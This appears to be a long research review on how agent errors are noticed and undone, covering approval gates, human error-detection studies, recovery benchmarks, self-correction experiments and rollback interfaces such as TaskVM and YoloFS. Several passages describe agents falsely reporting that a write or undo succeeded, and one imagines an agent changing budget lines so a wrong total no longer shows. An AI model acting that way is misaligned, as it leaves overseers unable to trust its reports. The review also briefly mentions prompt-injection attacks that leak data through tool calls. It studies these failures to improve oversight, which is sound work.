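Sorting calls by reversibility did not reduce the number of prompts here. Saving copies beforehand reduced it only from 1,904 to 1,903, because just 15 file changes in the whole collection qualified for a saved copy and only one of those was in a harmless run. The result might differ for an agent that mostly edits private files.

The gate did cover more attacks than a rule that prompts for every write. In 29 runs where Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular call, the gate would have prompted for all 29 calls and the write rule for 18. The other 11 calls involved visits to web pages, which can leak data through the address. When they treated such visits as ordinary reading, the gate's count also fell to 18. A rule limited to high-severity calls needed only 1,087 prompts in the harmless runs but covered nine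 of the 29 attacks.

All the recordings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and newer agents may choose a different mix of calls. Nobody answered the prompts, so the counts measure interruptions, not how many bad calls a person would have refused.

In the shared project, if the runtime had saved the old total, this gate would have the same weakness as POLAR, because it would prompt the user about the email but not about call 1. Prompting about every write would at least show the user the change from 400 to 450, but it would take five prompts, and the user should approve all but the first.

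## How people and agents notice mistakes

Suppose the user approves call 1 and the agent writes 450 into the budget. Even if the runtime saved the old total, nobody will ask to restore it until they notice that 450 is wrong.

### Comparing a result with an intention

People usually notice an error because the result differs from what they meant or expected. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, divides this into three parts: feedback about the result, a reference value to compare it with, and a process that makes the comparison. Writers who delete the wrong paragraph have all three, since they see the gap, remember what they meant to delete, and are already looking at the page. A user who opens the budget and sees 450 has nothing to compare it with unless they remember the right total or look it up.

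In a 1990 study that Alexander summarises, Sellen asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day and how they noticed it.

| What made people notice the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The outcome was not what they expected | 39.5% |
| Something reminded them of an action they had forgotten | 26.2% |
| Another person stepped in | 15.6% |
| They caught the wrong action itself, often while doing it | 11.2% |
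| Something physically stopped them, like a key that won't turn | 7.6% |

People can only report errors they have noticed, so these figures don't show how many they missed.

### Slips, lapses and mistaken plans

Slips are often easier to notice than mistakes, which psychologists define as wrong intentions carried out as planned. Psychologists also distinguish lapses, in which someone forgets to do something. Call 1 would be a slip if the agent meant to write 400, and a mistake if it concluded from an old email that the total should be 450.

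People can notice a slip by comparing the result with what they intended, but this check doesn't reveal a mistake, because the result matches the intention. Alexander describes pilots who misunderstand an air traffic controller's instruction. Their instruments show that the aircraft is doing what they intended, and only the controller knows that it should be doing something else. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the psychologist James Reason's warning that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and that people may still debate them after someone detects them.

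Alexander summarises two laboratory studies that measured how often people notice their own errors. In Allwood (1984), 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems and noticed 69% of their errors. In Rizzo and colleagues (1987), 16 people solved problems with a database program and noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. The next table gives the share of each kind of error that people missed.

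| Study | Slips | Wrong choice of a familiar method | Wrong reasoning about a new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistics problems | 13% | 48% | Not given |
| Rizzo, tasks of varying complexity | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo, repeated searches of one record | 5% | 6% | 32% |

In Allwood's study, people missed far more mistakes than slips. Rizzo, whose figures for slips include lapses, found almost no difference in the first set of tasks. The kind of error therefore affects detection more on some tasks than on others.

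Rizzo's participants usually recognised slips directly, without first seeing an odd result, but noticed faulty reasoning mainly because a result looked strange. Similarly, *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) found that people most often caught their own errors when a calculation produced an extreme value. They noticed 25 of 56 errors, and instructions to check each step led to the removal of nine.

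People at work can miss far more of their mistakes than people in a laboratory. In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, also in Alexander's summary, an observer watched nine nurses make 93 medication errors, and the nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were omitted doses. Barker estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year, while staff had filed 36 reports.

Alexander's own study covers 245 errors that airline pilots described in reports to a US safety database. Where the report made clear who noticed the error, it was air traffic control in 53% of cases, the pilot who had made it in 24% and another crew member in 19%. There was no significant difference between slips and mistakes, probably because pilots usually correct a slip before it becomes serious enough to report. An agent's user is in much the same position as the controller, since the errors that reach the user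 are the ones the agent didn't catch.

When someone in the cockpit noticed a mistake, the most common reason was a routine check (31%). Alarms accounted for 13%. For lapses, routine checks accounted for 47%, which makes sense because an omitted action has no visible result to attract attention.

### Undo as a sign that someone noticed

When people press undo, they have often just noticed a mistake, so a log of undo commands is also a partial log of errors. In *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (2009), Akers, Simpson and colleagues tested whether software designers could use such a log to find the parts of a program that cause trouble.

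Researchers gave 35 people 15 minutes to draw a bridge or a furnished room in SketchUp, a 3D modeling program. Participants could press a button to report a problem. Software then extracted a short video clip around each report and each use of undo or erase, and the participants explained in pairs what had happened. The researchers specified what to draw because people who choose their own goals also press undo when they change their minds.

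The clips revealed 95 different problems. Undo and erase events together revealed 74 of them, including 23 of the 25 that independent raters considered severe. Of 324 usable clips, 64 showed no problem, nearly all of them from erasing temporary lines and none from undo. The detection rate was high partly by luck, because some clips happened to show a second problem close to the one that had prompted the undo.

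The log also included problems that people had chosen not to report. In 30 of the 52 explanations participants gave for not reporting a problem, they blamed themselves rather than the program. The same may happen with agents if users think they gave poor instructions and restore a checkpoint without reporting the problem.

A runtime could easily collect this evidence by recording which of an agent's calls people reverse. Some reversals would reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake, a possibility Akers and colleagues excluded by keeping the goal fixed. The record would also miss wrong results that the user does not notice, since people don't undo mistakes they haven't seen. Akers and colleagues' severity scale puts these results in the top category for impact, alongside data loss. A month without reversals could therefore mean that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody checked its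 work.

### Errors that researchers planted

*Lost in Recovery* tests whether agents that operate a computer through its screen go back after an error. The researchers needed errors for which they knew a correct earlier state, so they created them:

1. Each model attempted tasks from OSWorld and, with one exception, WindowsAgentArena, two collections of everyday computer tasks. The researchers kept the successful runs.
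2. They replayed each run's actions three times and discarded it unless it succeeded every time. This reduced the risk that a later failure would be due to chance.
3. They picked a step in the run as the target state. From there, they told the same model to go off track, usually for one step and in the longer tests for five. They kept the cases that the task's automatic checker then marked as failed.
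4. The agent had a limited number of steps, at most ten, to get back to the target state.
5. The researchers replayed the rest of the original run from wherever the agent had ended up. Recovery counted as a success only if the replay completed the task and the screen had matched the target almost exactly.

The replay is meant to catch changes that a screenshot can't show. For example, a hidden settings file may differ even though the screen looks the same, and replaying the old actions will then produce a different result.

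Twelve people judged cases in which this test disagreed with simpler ones. They sided with the test in 63% of its disagreements with a version without replay, and in 82% of its disagreements with a version without screen comparison. They sided with it in only 54% of its disagreements with GPT-5.4 acting as the judge, so on disputed cases the test was barely better than asking a strong model.

In the first experiment, the agent continued from the planted error with its usual instructions. In the second, the researchers told it to go back and showed it the target state. This instruction raised the recovery rate by 17.86 percentage points on average. The three general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, improved most. The two models with extra training in computer use improved less, perhaps because that training consisted of runs that went straight to the goal.

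A third experiment tested whether returning to an earlier state helps an agent finish its task. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked every step for errors and chose the state to return to. The agent then had up to ten steps to reach that state before it resumed the task. The table gives results on OSWorld.

| Model | Went back unprompted, 2 steps allowed | Went back unprompted, 10 steps allowed | Task success, no recovery | Task success, with recovery |
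|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.98% | 6.37% | 70.27% | 71.81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.85% | 5.15% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.04% | 5.29% | 38.76% | 41.56% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.26% | 7.82% | 17.25% | 15.74% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.86% | 1.44% | 54.88% | 51.55% |

The low rates of unprompted recovery may understate how often agents corrected their mistakes, because the test counts only backward recovery. An agent that corrected the error and continued towards the goal would no longer be on the target screen, so the test would count it as having failed. This may be why the three general-purpose models scored lower when they had more steps. However, the agents' written reasoning suggests that they rarely tried to go back.

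The gain from the explicit instruction is also little evidence of how well the agent notices mistakes. The researchers told the agent that it should go back and which state to return to, so they had already completed the first three recovery steps for it. The improvement was in the fourth step, the reversal itself.

The effects on task success are small and were measured in only two runs per model. Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.54 points and Qwen3.5-9B gained 2.80, though Qwen's runs varied considerably. In a separate comparison with three runs, Qwen3.5-9B gained 4.88 points when it could see the full history up to the target state. The two specialised models' scores fell, probably because a failed attempt to go back left them in a worse state than the original error had.

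Some agents also failed at the last recovery step, checking the result. One had to restore a state in which a font menu was open. A terminal window now covered the screen, but the agent scrolled as if the menu were still there. An agent that makes this error could easily report that an undo succeeded when it did not.

These models are no longer the newest, and the results can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra or other recent ones.

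### What agent benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks would not show whether newer models have improved at this. *Always-On Agents* reviews how researchers test agents and finds that widely used benchmarks rarely measure recovery. AppWorld, for example, lets agents change data in simulated applications and then checks whether the changes are correct. It doesn't check whether anyone could have traced a wrong change to the call that made it and undone the change. It also doesn't repeat an irreversible call to see whether the effect happens twice.

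Suppose two agents tidy the shared project and both leave the total wrong, at 450. The first agent's runtime saved the old value and recorded which call replaced it, while the second's kept no record. A benchmark that inspects only the final files would give both agents the same failing score, although the first error takes a moment to repair and the second may take an afternoon.

The survey compares 12 representative benchmarks on six demands of long-running agents and finds that almost none test recovery. It uses "recovery" to mean repairing the damage after an agent has relied on a bad memory, which is narrower than recovery from any wrong action. The survey found no benchmark that combined real actions, recovery and a privacy boundary. WorkArena and OSWorld also reset the environment after each task, so they cannot measure a mistake that comes to light a week later.

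Tests of recovery now exist, including UndoBench and *Lost in Recovery*. But an agent's score on an ordinary benchmark gives almost no indication of how well the agent or its user could recover when the agent gets a task wrong.

### A model's own errors and other people's

An agent may fail to undo an error because it doesn't notice it. Language models often correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and measured it at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were evidently able to correct many of these errors but did not do so without the prompt.

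In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the labels that a runtime attaches to each message to identify its source as the user, a tool or the model itself. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work. In the other versions of the test, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the agent's memory.

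The models rejected a false claim much more often when it seemed to come from somewhere other than their own reasoning. The increase was statistically significant in ten of twelve settings, where it ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 53.3% of the false claims in its own reasoning and 93.3% when they appeared as a user's message. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none in its own reasoning and 86.7% when they appeared as memory entries. Each setting had only 30 cases. Part of the effect came from separating the claim from the surrounding text, even without labeling its source.

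Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model explicitly rejected the claim. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so relabelling did little to improve their final answers. An unmentioned error is harmless in an arithmetic exercise, where only the answer counts, but not when an agent has already acted on it. If the agent writes 450 in the budget, works out 400 two steps later without mentioning the change, and uses 400 in its summary, the summary is right but the file is still wrong, and nothing prompts a repair unless the agent recognises the earlier step as an error.

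A runtime could try to use this effect by showing an agent its earlier calls as an outside log to inspect. These experiments tested arithmetic and logic puzzles, not tool calls. The models seldom adopted a false claim just because it came from outside, but they lost that resistance when told to trust the claim without verifying it. An agent might therefore check a log less carefully if the runtime presents it as authoritative.

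### Noticing is easier than correcting

A model asked to review its work may also change things that were right. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had five models answer questions and then reconsider. On questions with objective answers, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect some of their errors. On a task that called for a subjective rating, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

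Even on the objective questions, reconsidering did not improve accuracy. One model fell from 75.0% to 74.1% and another from 82.9% to 80.7%. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, these two models' accuracy rose only to 77.6% and 87.2%. They had corrected about 10% and 25% of their errors, whereas guessing again at random would have corrected about a third.

Models' weak ability to correct themselves is a good argument for giving agents undo. An agent that suspects call 1 was wrong may well produce another wrong total if it has to recalculate. If the runtime saved the old value, 400, the agent can restore it without recalculating, though it still has to pick the right call to undo.

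False alarms remain a problem, even in newer models. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a flaw in a computer simulation invalidates a recommendation based on it. Thirteen models made choices and then reviewed them. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra was already good at spotting invalid recommendations, and improved mainly by restoring valid ones it had wrongly rejected. An agent that reviews its decisions as Terra did and undoes everything it doubts will remove nearly as much good work as bad.

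A second reviewer helps more if it makes different errors from the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when both came from the same model and by 37% to 46% when they came from different models. A different model therefore adds somewhat more, but the paper also cites earlier research in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If an old email leads one model to the answer that the total should be 450, it may well lead another to the same answer.

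*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) provides a rare record of who notices which errors during real work. A lead agent worked with a person and several other agents. Over three experiments, the lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors the team corrected and caught 41% to 48% of them, including many of its own. The same participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7% to 13% of corrections.

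The person's share was smallest in the second experiment, where 8% of all corrections came from the person catching an error somebody else had introduced, and 42% came from the other agents doing so. The lead agent in that experiment had a smaller context window, which the runtime had to condense 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other experiments. The other agents corrected many of its statements about their own programs, which they could check directly. As in Sellen's study, these figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

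### Logs, rereading and tests

Agents have some advantages over people in noticing mistakes. A person who worked on a budget yesterday may not remember which cells they changed, but a runtime can list every call. An agent can reread a file in seconds. It can also run the same check after every call without getting bored, whereas Allwood's participants caught only 2% of their slips and 5% of their wrong methods through routine checks. Such checks accounted for nearly half of the lapses noticed in the cockpit, so routine checking could be where agents can most easily do better than people.

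A log is useful only if the agent consults it and draws the right conclusion. *Always-On Agents* describes research in which agents often had the right fact available and still answered wrongly. In another test, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but not its source was worse than no memory, because the agent had no way to discover that the conclusion was wrong. The log entry for call 1 should therefore record where the agent got 450 as well as that it wrote that value.

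Rereading the file is the best protection against false reports of completion. An agent may say that it has updated a file when the write failed, or that it has restored a total when it only requested the restoration. Comparing the file with the report exposes these errors, and a program can often do this without the model. The better benchmarks already judge an agent by the state it leaves behind instead of by its final message. But rereading can confirm only that the file contains what the agent intended. The agent's report that it tidied the project and set the total to 450 would be true even if those changes were mistakes.

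Automatic tests can provide a reference value that doesn't come from the agent's own beliefs. Chen and colleagues note that when models do correct themselves, the signal usually comes from outside, for instance from running the code. Programming suits agents well because a failing test exposes a wrong plan as readily as a slip. Office work has fewer such tests, though adding up the budget lines is one.

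The next table applies three checks to call 1. It assumes that the agent wrote down what it planned to do before it acted.

| How the total became 450 | Compare the call with the agent's plan | Reread the file | Add up the budget lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent planned to keep 400 but wrote 450 | Finds the error | Finds it if the agent also consults the plan | Finds it if the lines add up to 400 |
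| The agent misread the request and planned to write 450 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds it if the lines add up to 400 |
| The agent relied on an outdated email and changed a line to match | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

The test in the last column works only if the agent does not change the budget lines. An agent that finds that the lines do not add up to 450 might change one so that they do, which would remove the last visible sign of the error.

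In the third row, the file, the plan and the arithmetic all agree. The right total exists only outside the agent's work, perhaps in a newer email or in the memory of the person who set the budget. An agent could find the email if it knew to search for one. Otherwise, that person has to see the number, and they are unlikely to open the budget to check it if the agent reports only that it tidied the folder.

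## Interfaces for reversing an agent's work

An agent could report that the budget total went from 400 to 450, rather than only that it tidied the folder. A user who knows the right figure could then spot the mistake without opening the file. But the report has to describe the changes more fully than an Edit menu does, because the user did not make them.

An agent's user has no memory of doing the work, and may return hours later to hundreds of changes, some of them made by colleagues. Of the reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that say whether or when the user noticed, 83% say the user noticed immediately, 10% later, and 8% never. The last group consists mostly of silent leaks reported by security researchers. Late discovery is probably more common than these reports suggest.

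*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which Amershi, Weld and colleagues published in 2019, advises designers to communicate what the system does, make its limits clear and support efficient correction, as Yang and colleagues summarise it. The advice still holds, but an agent's user has to find an error before they can correct it.

### What the user needs to see

The simplest report is a list of every tool call. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that study participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed an agent's long list of steps. Summaries were shorter but could hide errors in individual steps.

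A returning user needs to know three things:

- **What changed.** This means the net result. If an agent renamed a folder twice, the user needs the first and last names. The format matters too. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a system for agents that do office work, shows spreadsheet changes by row and cell, and presentation changes by slide.
- **What should have stayed the same.** A list of changes may include the budget total without showing that the total was outside the task.
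- **What can still be reversed.** The user needs to know how, until when, and what would happen to later work.

Software can identify what changed by comparing the files before and after, but it can't determine what should have stayed the same unless somebody has specified it. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an analysis of agent incidents, a change can be undone only if the operation saved the information needed to reverse it, so an interface can't add undo afterwards.

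### Desired, preserved and observed state

TaskVM, the prototype that Yang and colleagues built, puts all three on one screen. It is for agents that work in several applications by clicking and typing. It describes a task by its results instead of its steps:

- The **desired state** contains the values the user wants the agent to establish.
- The **preserved state** contains facts that the agent must leave alone.
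- The **observed state** contains what the applications currently show.

In one of the paper's examples, a user postpones a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay as it is. With invented dates, the screen might show this halfway through:

| Fact | Desired | Preserved | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Wednesday | | Wednesday |
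| Team announcement | Wednesday | | Tuesday |
| Flight booking | | Friday, 9 am | Friday, 9 am |

The task is complete only when the observed state matches both the desired and the preserved state. Here the announcement is still wrong, so the task is incomplete. If the user changes a desired value, the observed value stays the same until the agent has acted and a new screenshot confirms the result. If a colleague changes a value in the meantime, TaskVM marks a conflict instead of overwriting the colleague's change.

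The agent can't declare its own task complete. A separate verifier, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, examines fresh screenshots. It looks for evidence that the agent made the requested change and checks that the preserved facts are still the same.

This check has limits. In the experiments, the agent and the verifier used the same model, so they could make the same mistake. A screenshot also can't prove that the underlying system changed. A booking page may show a new date even though the airline's database has not processed the change.

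The verifier also protects only facts that someone has listed. If the user of the shared project had listed the total of 400 as something to preserve, the verifier could have caught call 1 immediately. But a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not think to protect a number in a spreadsheet.

### A rollback with one irreversible step

TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Suppose an agent moves a meeting in the calendar, sends a colleague the new time and pays a non-refundable fee for a room. The user then decides the meeting should not have moved.

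1. The user pauses the agent, which stops at the end of its current step, and asks for a rollback.
2. TaskVM works out a recovery plan from its record of completed actions.
3. A dialog shows which steps it can restore and marks the payment as something it can't compensate for.
4. If the user goes ahead, TaskVM moves the calendar entry back and sends the colleague a cancellation message, using the same buttons and text boxes that a person would.
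5. It leaves the payment alone and locks it on the screen with a label that explains why.

The meeting is back at its old time, but the colleague has two messages and the fee has not been refunded. A "task undone" notice would be false. Listing the three outcomes separately would be more accurate, and the user would know to ask the venue about the fee.

Even a careful label for an action's reversibility can be too simple. Yang and colleagues give an erroneous notification as an example of a compensatable action, but they treat a sent chat message as irreversible in one task of their user study. Both labels are defensible, because how much a second message can repair depends on what was wrong with the first. The label should therefore specify what the user can get back.

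The interface should also show any deadline for undoing an action. Waghmare and Sufi propose tool descriptions with an optional field for how long undo remains available. A runtime could use this field to tell the user, for example, that a deleted draft is recoverable until 31 March.

### TaskVM's benchmark results

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks in simulated applications. One agent acted directly on what it saw, and the other wrote a plan first. All three systems used GPT-5.6 Sol. A run counted as a strict pass only if it met every applicable requirement, such as reaching the right final state and leaving protected fields alone.

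| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed strictly | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of requirements met | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Earlier state restored, where the test applied | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Average time per task | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

TaskVM's lead in strict passes is small. It passed six tasks that the direct agent failed and failed three that the direct agent passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

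The difference in restoring earlier states is clearer, but it arose because the other two agents had no restore command. The result shows that a rollback command is useful, but not that TaskVM's version is better than another would be. Even with the command, TaskVM strictly passed only one of the three tasks designed to test rollback. None of the systems passed any of the three tasks built around an irreversible action, where accurate labels matter most.

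### Feeling in control and recovering

In a separate study, 37 people used both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise an agent. The researchers replayed recorded runs with the same events and errors in both interfaces, so that the agent's behaviour would not differ. Something changed partway through each task, such as the experimenter announcing a new goal or asking for an undo after a message had gone out.

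The next table gives the main results. The effect size, *d_z*, is the average difference between each person's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Values around 0.5 are usually considered medium.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat | *d_z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control over recovery (1–7) | 5.56 | 4.63 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Knew how to stop or redirect the agent (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.43 | 0.58 | 0.004 |
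| Trust (1–7) | 5.54 | 4.36 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| Satisfaction with support (1–7) | 5.66 | 4.95 | 0.42 | 0.022 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 29.8 | 39.1 | −0.36 | 0.094 |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Correct interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 0 | 1.0 |

People felt more in control with TaskVM and trusted it more, but their interventions were no more likely to be correct. Yang and colleagues treat the equal success rates as a check that neither setup made intervening easier, not as a comparison of how well the interfaces work. The runs were recordings, so the study could not test whether a rollback would have repaired anything.

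The pattern behind the equal rates is also odd. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success on the two interfaces were unrelated, about nine people should have succeeded with both. The paper attributes the pattern to individual behaviour, but how the researchers assigned or scored the tests may have contributed.

Eleven participants used the rollback control a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two used it a total of four times with chat. Thirteen of the 17 TaskVM rollbacks were in tasks where nobody had asked for an undo. This shows that people wanted to go back, but not whether they chose the right moment or state.

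The study also tested whether people understood what the agent had done. They answered 85% of the questions correctly with TaskVM and 73% with chat, but only eight people answered questions in both conditions, too few for a reliable comparison. Average confidence was about 70% with each interface, but only 57% of people got every question right with TaskVM and 45% with chat, so people were overconfident with both, though less so with TaskVM.

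Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live agent on tasks they chose themselves. Their average workload score was 15.5, compared with 25.2 in their earlier TaskVM sessions (*d_z* = −0.83) and 49.9 in their chat sessions (*d_z* = −1.43). They were not typical of the whole group. In the first study, TaskVM had lowered their workload by 24.7 points compared with chat, but had made almost no difference for those who didn't return. The follow-up also used different tasks, had no chat condition, and did not score task success. Two of the 14 asked for more automatic help with checkpoints, such as one at every step, and four described failures by the agent itself, such as endless retries.

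### Holding changes for one review

TaskVM's agent acts on live applications, so a mistake takes effect before anyone reviews it. Another approach is staging, in which the runtime keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until a person accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system called YoloFS that does this:

1. The agent runs a command. It sees the files change as usual, but the originals stay as they were.
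2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the agent sees an effect it didn't want, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes.
4. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit its own work.

The paper tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage by itself in eight.

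In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied a project to a new location and then deleted the source folder, which the agent took to be normal. YoloFS still held these changes for review, so a person could have rejected them. But the researchers did not test whether people would notice the damage. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a real session could produce a far longer list of changes.

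In the shared project, staging would keep the wrong total out of the real budget until the user reviewed the changes. The user would still have to recognise 450 as wrong, and staging files would not stop the email in call 4. The user could only commit or discard the whole session, so to keep the good edits, they would have to correct the total before committing.

Long reviews may be easier if the interface groups related changes. *Rasoi* (Sahni and Zhang, 2026) uses diagrams to show how each of an agent's edits changed a program's structure. Twelve developers used the diagrams on their own projects for a week, and the diagrams helped them see whether changes stayed within the task and notice unexpected restructuring. Sahni and Zhang think the main value of such tools is giving developers more confidence in their own evaluation.

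However, confidence is a poor measure of whether a review worked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also tested a redesigned interface, which made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

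### Does an undo button make people less careful?

An undo button that leads users to believe everything is reversible would give them less reason to check an agent's work. Mistakes would then tend to go unnoticed for longer, which makes them harder to undo.

*Just Undo It* (2024) offers some support for this concern. Thirty-two people built towers of blocks in virtual reality, with another person present and with different kinds of undo. They felt much more able to recover from mistakes when they could rewind their own actions or the whole scene than when they had no undo. One participant reported the "confidence to take risks", while some said they acted more thoughtfully without undo. No kind of undo led to significantly taller towers than having none. The participants did the work themselves and could see a tower fall, so the experiment provides little evidence about how closely people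 watch an agent.

TaskVM's results can support either side. Trust rose without a reliable gain in accuracy, as the objection predicts. But people were less overconfident with TaskVM and took somewhat longer to intervene, which may mean that they looked more carefully. TaskVM differed from the chat interface in many ways besides the rollback button, so neither result can be attributed to the button.

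People may also watch an agent less because it has done well so far. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), users' ratings of how much they relied on an agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7 as they used it. One user said they would intervene more at first, then let it act more independently once it had proved consistent.

In a direct test, two groups would use the same agent with the same planted errors, but only one group would have an undo button. Researchers would count how many errors each group caught in time. The test would need to run long enough for participants to form habits.

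Until someone runs it, designers have reason to state exactly what undo covers. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave an agent wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. People who adjust their caution this way need to know which actions they can reverse and which ones others will see. For call 1, the interface could show "450, was 400; can be restored until someone edits this cell". Unlike a plain undo button, this shows the user which number to check and why to check it soon.
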